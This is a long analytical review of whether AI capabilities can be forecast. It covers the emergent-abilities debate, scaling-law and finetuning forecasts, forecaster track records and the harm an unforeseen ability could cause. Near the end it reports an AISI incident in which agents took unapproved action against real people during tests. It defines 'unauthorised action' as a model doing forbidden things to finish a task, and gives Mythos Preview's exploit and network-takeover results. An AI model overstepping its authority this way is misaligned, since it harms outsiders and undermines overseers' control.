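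Better testing is less help against unrecognised uses, because these depend on what people want and what other resources they have. Participants at the Stanford workshop on GPT-3 found its uses hard to list, partly because they expected users to keep finding new abilities. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) describes an engineer who prompted ChatGPT to act as a computer terminal and run simple code. That use was harmless, but an ability such as CLIP's place recognition can help someone organise an album or find a person in hiding, and its accuracy score is the same in either case.

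### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have argued most about unpredicted abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The scores stay near chance as models grow, then rise well above it past a certain size.

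"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that appeared only in larger models. GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and four- or five-digit numbers only at 175 billion. When given one example, GPT-3 models of every size did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, suspected that its design or training method was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters.

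Sudden jumps in performance as models grew appeared in only about 5% of the 204 tasks in BIG-bench, which researchers contributed to test the limits of language models. One task asked which film a row of emojis represented. A small model answered that the movie was about "a man who is a man who is a man", a medium-sized one guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the largest correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. But when the organisers made the task multiple choice, performance improved more gradually with size, according to Quanta Magazine.

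The model size at which an ability appears has also changed over time. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 models began to do better than guessing on the MMLU exam at 175 billion parameters, but the smallest Qwen3 model, with only 0.6 billion, later beat GPT-3 on it. The definition therefore works only for comparing models trained in much the same way, as Wei and colleagues recognised when they warned that better data could lower the threshold.

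In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability

p × p × … × p = p¹⁰.

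| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |

Increasing p from 0.6 to 0.95 lifts the score from 0.6% to 60%, a hundredfold increase, although nothing abrupt happens at any step. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 0.6% will score zero more than half the time, so it will seem to lack the ability altogether.

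The same reasoning applies to GPT-3's addition of three-digit numbers. The model with about 6 billion parameters scored 1%, the 13-billion model 8%, and the 175-billion model 80%. If each answer has three digits and the model must get all of them right, its success rates per digit are about 22%, 43% and 93%. The last step looks dramatic partly because it covers a thirteenfold increase in size. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real errors, but it shows how steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored.

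"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether abilities can seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of how answers are scored. It scores the same GPT-3 answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems under two rules. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when only a perfect answer counted, but performance improved smoothly with model size when the score reflected how many pieces of the answer needed correcting. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. The paper also deliberately produces new "emergent" abilities in networks that classify images, by giving credit only when a network classifies every image in a group correctly.

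Schaeffer's team then looked at the BIG-bench abilities that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had listed as emergent. More than 92% had appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer. The other gives full credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise. A slight change in the model's probabilities can therefore raise the score from zero to full credit.

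Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They warned that exact matching may make steady gains look like emergence, and they found that the loss on six BIG-bench tasks improved even among models too small to score above chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which need no long string of correct steps, and that they could not tell from the smooth fall in loss at what size the score would start to rise.

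### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied by comparing models on loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they were trained.

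Eight of the tests improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems, one of each in English and in Chinese. Every model scored at the level of guessing on these four until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its scores began to rise. The format of the questions does not explain this, because a multiple-choice reading test with a format much like that of the exams improved from the start. The researchers suspect that the four tests are simply harder.

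To answer Schaeffer's objection, they rescored the two exams with smooth measures. One was the probability the model assigned to the right answer, which also started to improve only after models crossed the threshold. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It improved before models crossed the threshold, even though they had not learned any answers, because a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75.

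This also weakens part of the case that sudden abilities are a mirage. Schaeffer's team had shown that abilities of Google's LaMDA models stopped looking sudden when the team measured them with the Brier score. But that smooth improvement is evidence of gradual learning only where the model scores better than it would by giving every answer equal probability.

Du and colleagues give good evidence that some thresholds do not come from the scoring rule. But they found that scores start to climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, rather than jumping. They also didn't apply smooth scoring to the mathematical problems, where the final answer has to be exactly right and Schaeffer's explanation fits best. The 2.2 figure holds only for models with the same training text and vocabulary, so another company could not use it.

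*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden shifts at the same point in several continuous measures, including the length of the words the models produce and the range of their vocabulary.

The results of Schaeffer's and Du's teams are compatible. Steady progress can look like a jump when an answer has many parts, and models can also start to learn some subjects late. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities. The science committee of the US House of Representatives went further and, according to CSET, described the original claim as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

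### Sudden changes and unpredictable ones

The dispute confuses suddenness with unpredictability. A sudden change can be easy to predict, as when a thermometer shows that water is about to boil. In the ten-step example, a team that measured per-step success rates of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in successive models could work out that the next model, at 0.95, would finish the whole task about 60% of the time.

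A smooth change can also surprise people who track the wrong measure. Suppose the ten steps are those of breaking into a computer network, and the success rate at each step rises by ten percentage points with each new model. A team that counts only complete break-ins sees a rate of 0.6% for one model and 2.8% for the next, and may decide that little is happening, but two models later the rate is 35%.

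Average loss is an even worse guide to a rare skill. If one token in a million depends on the skill, and the loss on those tokens falls by 3, the probability of the right token rises about twentyfold, but the average loss falls by only 0.000003, which nobody would notice. A scaling law can therefore predict the average loss very accurately while giving researchers no way to tell that a model has learned something dangerous.

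The main difficulty is choosing the right measure in advance. Researchers devised the smooth measures for arithmetic only after they had seen the jumps. For more complicated tasks, they may not know what to measure. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation study in which teams spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some of them using a language model, to test whether the model improved the plans. There is no obvious smooth measure that would show how large a future model would have to be to make a difference. A threshold in loss is no easier to use in advance, because developers learn where it is only when a first model crosses it. They can then calculate when similar models will cross it.

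The third premise depends more on whether designers can predict an ability than on how suddenly it appears. Suddenness still matters in practice because it leaves less time to react. The all-or-nothing scores that produce many of the jumps are also often the ones that matter, since a program that almost works or a break-in that almost succeeds is not much use.

### Emergence in physics and philosophy

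Wei and colleagues trace their idea to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that even someone who knew all the laws governing elementary particles could not simply derive from them how large collections of particles behave. In his view, each level of complexity needs its own concepts and laws, so chemistry is more than applied particle physics. His argument does not require the new behaviour to appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues adopted a looser version from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which a change in quantity leads to a change in the kind of behaviour.

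In 1997, the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a more exact idea, weak emergence. A property of a whole system is weakly emergent if it follows entirely from the parts and how they interact, but nobody can derive it except by simulating the system step by step. Bedau thought such properties were "the rule rather than the exception". Many abilities of neural networks seem to qualify, because researchers usually have to train a network and run it to find out what it can do. A scaling law, however, gives a good estimate of a network's loss without the full training run. Of the older ideas, Bedau's comes closest to describing an unpredicted ability. It depends on whether a property can be predicted without simulating the whole system, which the smooth measures of Schaeffer's team would also make possible if researchers could find them in advance.

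*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It treats an ability as emergent only if the network has formed a new internal organisation that people can describe more briefly than by listing the network's parameters, and that shorter description still predicts what the network will do. The paper's example is fluid dynamics, which predicts how water flows from a few quantities, such as pressure and mass, without following each molecule.

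Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of emergence from inside the network, and by their standard a sudden jump in test scores proves very little. A program may do nothing until someone adds the last piece of code and then work perfectly, but they would not call that emergence. It is also not enough that nobody trained for an ability, because the training text may contain it in some form.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on written lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) gives the network's size as eight layers, with 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The network learned to predict legal moves, not good ones. Li's team then trained a second, smaller network,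 which could work out from the first one's internal numbers which discs lay on which squares. When they altered those numbers as if a disc had changed colour, the first network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

Nobody had tried to give the network an internal board, and it did not depend on a jump in the network's size. Krakauer and colleagues cite later work suggesting that the network relies on many separate rules of thumb instead of one compact model of the board. They also see only weak evidence that it uses the board to choose moves. The editing experiment seems to be stronger evidence of this than they allow, but it doesn't settle how compact the board model is.

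Emergence in this strict sense would make models easier to anticipate. Engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because steel has stable large-scale properties. If researchers found an equally compact description of how a network plans or reasons, they could use it to predict what the network would do in untested situations. If a network's abilities are mostly a large collection of separate tricks, no such description exists, and developers have to look for the tricks one at a time.

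## How well developers can forecast capabilities

Developers can try to predict a large model's abilities from the results of smaller ones, even if nobody can describe how the network works inside. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, was the first full statement of the view that a model's overall loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation, while its particular abilities remain unpredictable. The paper compared this to weather, where the average temperature for a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

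Some capabilities have improved abruptly as models grew. GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition leapt between its two largest versions. DeepMind's Gopher models did little better than guessing on the MMLU exam at sizes below 6 billion parameters, but the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. A family of Google models that write programs hardly improved over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when its size doubled to 138 billion parameters.

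These examples now look weaker than they did in 2022. All-or-nothing scoring explains much of the jump in addition scores. The Gopher comparison includes no model between 6 billion and 280 billion parameters, so a steady climb would give the same two scores. In programming, OpenAI successfully forecast a score only a year later.

Ganguli and colleagues also made an argument that does not depend on jumps. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for it, and developers cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought of. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that with the right input they could get it to discuss any topic. The Anthropic researchers also ran an experiment and found that larger language models were better at recommending products, with very little training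 for that purpose.

### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made from much smaller models. One was of GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its prediction error. Researchers fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from it. The curve accurately predicted the final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

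The other forecast was of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, the set of programming problems on which OpenAI had tested Codex. This time the smaller models had used at most a thousandth of the compute. The researchers found that success rates roughly followed

−ln p = α/Cᵝ,

where p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, C is the training compute, and α and β are constants that come out of the fit. (OpenAI averaged the left side over a group of problems.)

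The logarithm lets researchers use differences between very low success rates. Suppose one small model solves a problem 2% of the time, and another with ten times the compute solves it 10% of the time. Then −ln p has fallen from 3.9 to 2.3, or by 41%. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in compute, the success rate will rise to 26%, then 45%, then 63%. A developer can therefore forecast a useful skill from models that still fail at least 90% of the time.

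But the method needs at least a few successes, because zero has no logarithm and measuring a success rate of one in 100,000 takes hundreds of thousands of attempts. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and published a chart for the third-easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the other five forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

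OpenAI also described a task on which this approach would have failed. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking from its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, so extrapolating would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applied OpenAI's formula to school mathematics problems and varied the number of attempts a model gets. With more attempts, the exponent β rose from 0.12 to 0.375. Ignoring a constant the study adds to the formula, ten times the compute cuts −ln p by about a quarter at the lower exponent and by more than half at the higher one. The same model can therefore seem to improve slowly or quickly depending on how many attempts the forecaster allows.

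### Abilities that smaller models lack

OpenAI's method does not help if every existing model scores at the level of guessing. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to forecast in that situation. They finetuned models, which means training finished models further on examples of one task, and found that these models begin to beat chance at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in their prompts. Finetuning therefore brings out the ability in weaker models, and the more examples the researchers use, the weaker the model can be.

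Snell and colleagues used this to make a forecast. They finetuned weak models on different amounts of data and found the loss at which scores started to rise for each amount. They then fitted a curve to these points and extended it back to the few examples that fit in a prompt. The loss at that end of the curve is where a model without finetuning should start to show the ability.

To test the method, they used versions of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then discarded their strongest small models to see how early the method could make a good prediction. It worked using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed on the MMLU exam, and 3.9 times less for school mathematics. For a test of grammar and one of common sense,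 the factor was only about two. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold each year, these factors amount to about a year's warning at best and six months at worst.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. They predicted that larger versions of Meta's Llama 2 model, trained on the same data, would begin to make progress on a difficult programming test at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16% of the problems.

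This method is the most relevant to the third premise because it deals with abilities that models do not yet show. But the developer must already have named the ability and collected examples of it. Snell and colleagues also suspect that finetuning may be less effective for work that combines many skills, such as a long project. They note that OpenAI's coding forecast reached a thousandfold ahead.

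### What a known loss reveals

Since loss is so predictable, developers would ideally be able to infer a model's abilities from it. Du and colleagues found that models with the same training text and the same loss got about the same scores. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested how widely this holds by changing one ingredient of training at a time and comparing more than 6,000 saved versions of models. Changing the training data substantially altered the relationship between general loss and loss on test answers, while changing the model's size or the training settings had almost no effect. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a design without attention, made little difference.

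In their 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and say it holds even for abilities that are hard to predict. The correspondence is of limited use for forecasting, because a company that reaches a lower loss than anyone before has no earlier model to compare with. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers instead of the share of questions a model got right. Their Mamba model never did better than guessing on a set of hard science questions, yet its loss on the answers followed the fitted curve as well as it did on other tests.

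Some developers may be content with an upper limit on a model's scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of training compute. At 10²⁴ operations, about three times GPT-3's training compute, this limit was 83% for following instructions and 54% for hard mathematics. The researchers checked limits from older models against newer ones, but only at amounts of compute that the older models had already covered, so the check provides little evidence about a model bigger than any so far. Taking compute into account helped only moderately. The share of newer models under the limit was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a limit that ignored compute.

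In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) replace the general loss with measures more specific to the task. They give a model an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each token from the ones before it. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when given the earlier ones. They calculate 80 measures from these predictions, such as how often the model's top guess matches the expert's solution on rare tokens.

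The researchers tested these measures on 18 models from six families, using six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. They chose a combination of the measures using four of the tests, then used it to rank the models on the other two. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary web text. In another experiment, they used the measures early in a model's training to predict its later accuracy, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

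The gap between 0.36 and 0.81 is good evidence that general loss is a poor guide when models have learned from different data. However, the new method needs an expert solution from a person or model that can already do the task. In the ranking experiment, stronger AI models provided these solutions. For an ability that neither people nor existing models have, there would be no expert solution to compare with.

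### Tasks without a dependable trend

Successful forecasts get published more readily than failed ones, so it helps to look at a whole collection of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) improved along a smooth curve that a forecaster could have extended. On the others, as the loss fell, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

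Small choices could also change the result. On a test of questions about conversations, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when researchers measured the loss on web pages, but later when they measured it on computer code. Scores on a common-sense test followed a clean curve in one project but rose and fell in another, where the questions had fewer answer choices.

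The 39% comes from one set of models and tasks, and some of the irregular results are measurement faults, so it is not the share of all abilities that developers can forecast. On one reading test, for example, a trend seemed to be missing in one project only because its models' losses were too similar. Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties.

Lourie's 2026 study supports that expectation for the loss, though not for individual tasks. Small models are very sensitive to training settings, such as how far each round of training moves the parameters. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Many past forecasts may have failed because nobody had tuned the small models well enough. Even in well-tuned models, small errors grow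 as one extends the curve, so the researchers advise using small experiments to understand how a model behaves and being careful with exact predictions.

### Training the same model twice

Even a forecaster with perfect scaling curves would have to account for chance, because training starts from random parameter values and developers usually train a large model only once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same small networks, varying only the random starting values and the order of the training examples.

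In one experiment, researchers trained 200 copies of a network at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The share of successful copies rose gradually with network size. Someone who trained a single copy at each size could have seen either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on luck.

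Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model. They took the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last layer to random values 80 times, and trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When the questions made up 10% of the text, some copies scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. The low-scoring copies had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, which is a modest skill, and a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters learned it every time. The split also appeared when the researchers measured the loss on the answers instead of the score, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain it. It did not appear in the copies' overall training loss.

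This complicates the dispute over sudden jumps, because a jump can be real for one model while the chance of making it changes smoothly with model size. Too few trial runs can therefore mislead a developer. If 30% of small models would learn a skill, a developer who trains three of them has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none learn it.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of emergent capabilities in Pythia, a family of public language models with versions saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and ten models of each size trained from different random starts. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Models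 of the same size learned it at quite different points in training, though larger ones learned it earlier on average.

The skill depends on attention, which moves information between tokens. One attention head has to attend to the previous token, and another has to find where the same text appeared earlier and copy what followed. Before a model learned the task, these heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Then, within a short period of training, their attention concentrated on the right tokens, and the model's probability for the correct answer rose sharply.

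To check that attention was the cause, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from the first saved version that could do the task into the version just before it, which could not. Copying the patterns of the 16 most important heads was enough to recover most of the difference.

An artificial task shows why finding such a pattern may depend on chance. The network is given 16 random bits and must determine whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1. There are 560 ways to pick three bits out of 16. A network that uses two of the right bits and one wrong one does no better than a coin toss, so training provides little signal that it is close. When the researchers pushed the network's attention towards the right bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

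All these models are tiny by current standards, and both studies found that larger models learn a given skill more reliably. Luck may therefore matter little for a large model's basic skills. It could still matter for the hardest skills a model of that size can learn, but nobody has tested this by training a frontier model ten times.

### A warning during training

If an ability depends on a particular mechanism, developers could watch for the parts of that mechanism to form. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for the same skill of continuing a repeated sequence. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random start, and recorded when an attention head in each network began to attend to the previous token. Networks that reached this point earlier also tended to gain the skill earlier, with a correlation of 0.977 between the two orderings.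 The median gap between the two events was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run.

Watching the loss gave the same correlation but only 50 steps' notice, when the skill was already forming, so a high correlation alone does not make a warning useful. Howe also fixed the prediction rule in advance and tested it on new networks. The rule predicted the right interval for all 10 wider networks and for 9 of the 10 networks that learned a different artificial language.

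Howe then looked for cases where the rule failed. In one language, attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn the skill. Changing the rule to also require a slight improvement in behaviour removed these false alarms. Different training settings could more than double the time between the sign and the skill, but the sign consistently appeared after roughly 84% of the time it took to gain the skill. If that held for a large model that gained an ability on day 60 of its training, developers would get nine or ten days' warning.

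There is no evidence yet that the result would hold for other abilities or larger networks. The study covers a single ability in very small networks, and researchers already knew which sign to look for. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. A company with one large training run also lacks a set of comparable runs for testing its alarm, including some that cannot learn the ability.

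### How well people forecast

Developers and governments also rely on human judgement to forecast capabilities. At the end of 2024, AI Digest began a survey that asked people to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants as mostly junior people who expected rapid progress and saw a high risk of catastrophe. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a representative sample of experts.

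The forecasters' combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would worry about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. So they were more accurate on test scores, which are closest to what scaling curves predict, than on AI's effects in the world.

Some forecasts missed by more than the average suggests. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. This was above the median that earlier participants had predicted for the end of 2025, a year later. (OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems.) Later participants gave much higher forecasts. On a test of AI research engineering, participants had expected models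 to close most of the gap to the best human performance during 2025. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reported in May that a model with a total time budget of 32 hours had already passed the median human expert.

Expert panels' forecasts can be hard to interpret, and even harder to score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that has surveyed its members regularly since June 2025 and also draws on "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, in which the organisers presented the project, objected that they had reported answers about future scenarios as probabilities, although the question had not asked for probabilities. Treating another kind of estimate as a probability can mislead. For example, a candidate who is likely to get 55% of the vote has much more than a 55% chance of winning.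 The organisers changed the wording.

OpenAI has made a forecast about its own models. It aimed to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to the host of the interview *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, transcribed by The Transcript Desk. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for judging the first goal. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code to run finished models.

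Whether this matches a research intern's ability depends on the intern. The forecast got the general direction right, but "research intern" is too vague to specify which tasks the agents would master and which they would still fail.

### OpenAI's measurements of November 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its main models since GPT-3.5, a figure companies normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports it as log-perplexity, another name for loss. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of company code kept out of training.

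| Loss | Possible next tokens, if all were equally likely | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | under 2.2 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | unknown |

The middle column is e raised to the power of the loss. It falls only from 2.7 to 2.1 possible tokens between a chatbot and a system that settles open mathematical problems, and nothing in those numbers indicates mathematical ability. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects further major abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

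This is close to what Ganguli and colleagues argued four years earlier, but it comes from a company with far more data. In 2023, OpenAI planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before each large training run. Little came of that plan, because its 2026 essay gives only a range for the loss at which to expect surprises and doesn't say what they will be.

A forecast based only on the loss would also miss much of what has improved. Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering the loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi observes that OpenAI's chart shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

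Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The losses are comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test sample and divides text into the same tokens. But if the companies trained on different data, the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues give no reason to expect the two models to have the same abilities. Pachocki nevertheless wants developers to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they can monitor their models better. Such a limit could be useful because developers could follow it without knowing which ability will come next.

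### What developers can forecast now

The table lists the longest warning that each method has given in a published test.

| What to forecast | Method | Warning | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall loss | Curve fitted to small models | From 1/10,000 of the compute | OpenAI |
| Score on a test that small models sometimes pass | Curve fitted to their success rates | From 1/1,000 of the compute | OpenAI |
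| Later score of a model in training | Comparison with expert solutions | Over an 18-fold increase in compute | Patel and colleagues |
| When a missing ability will appear | Finetuning weaker models | Two to four times the compute | Snell and colleagues |
| When an ability will form during training | Watching for a known precursor | About the last sixth of the wait | Howe |
| An ability nobody has named | None | None | |

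Developers get less warning of an ability the further it is from what existing models can do. Performance on programming problems with automatic checks is the easiest to forecast, because small models solve a few of them and researchers can run thousands of attempts. Long real-world projects are much harder, since each attempt is expensive and partial success may be difficult to score. Most of these methods also predict what a model can do after its initial training, while much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

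The third premise is false if it means that designers can't predict any abilities. They can predict some, occasionally from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The weaker claim that they can't predict every ability is still true, because every successful forecast relied on a test that somebody had already written. To forecast a dangerous ability, a developer would need such a test, some small models that occasionally pass it, and training methods that stay roughly the same from the small models to the large one. If any of these is missing, the developer may learn of the ability only by testing the finished model or from its users.

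## How an unforeseen ability could cause harm

Many of the abilities that developers learned of only from the finished model or its users, such as GPT-3's arithmetic, have been harmless. The argument's fourth premise is that some unanticipated abilities are dangerous, and its fifth is that a dangerous ability can do harm before anyone has found and contained it. Four conditions must all hold for that to happen.

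1. The model has the ability, at a level that matters outside a test.
2. Someone uses the ability harmfully, or the model does so itself.
3. The target is exposed, because existing protections are too weak.
4. The harm comes before people discover the ability and defend against it.

The second condition depends heavily on how many people have access to the model. If one user in a million would use an ability to attack someone, a model with 50 users will probably have no such user, but a model with 100 million users will have about a hundred.

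The fourth condition is a race, because defending against the ability takes more time after it is discovered. A company may learn in an afternoon that its model can find security flaws in other people's software. The makers of that software then have to write fixes, and their customers have to install them, which can take months.

### Misuse, accident and unauthorised action

An unforeseen ability can cause harm in three ways. In *misuse*, a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm. In an *accident*, nobody intends harm, but someone sets up the task wrongly or the model misinterprets it. In *unauthorised action*, the model takes steps that its developers forbade or would never have approved, usually because those steps help it finish a task.

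In July 2026, some AI agents took unapproved action against real people and organisations during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but its *Incident Report* warns that harm may come from capable agents exceeding their authority inside a laboratory, and not only from people who misuse public models.

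Misuse requires different defences from accidents and unauthorised actions. Outsiders can misuse a model only once they have access to it, so a developer can limit misuse by choosing its customers carefully. Accidents and unauthorised actions can happen the first time the developer runs the model, even if it never releases the model to the public.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a general-purpose language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, largely because it was so good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write programs that exploit them, when a user asked. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system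 known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a working attack in the evening and had one the next morning.

Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, then repaired. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn these flaws into attacks on the unrepaired version, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many attempts it had, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the test as 250 trials. If the 181 successes came from those trials, the success rate rose from at most 1% to 72%.

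The attacks were less varied and less complete than these numbers make them look. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. The test also left out some of the browser's protections, so a success did not amount to taking over a user's computer. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. In all, it could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

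Other tests found smaller differences. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 898 known flaws in widely used software and a two-hour limit for each. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Source |
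|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks, Firefox | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Working attacks, 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 67% | 83% | Anthropic |
| Complete takeovers of the simulated network | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Average steps completed in the same simulation | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 | AISI |

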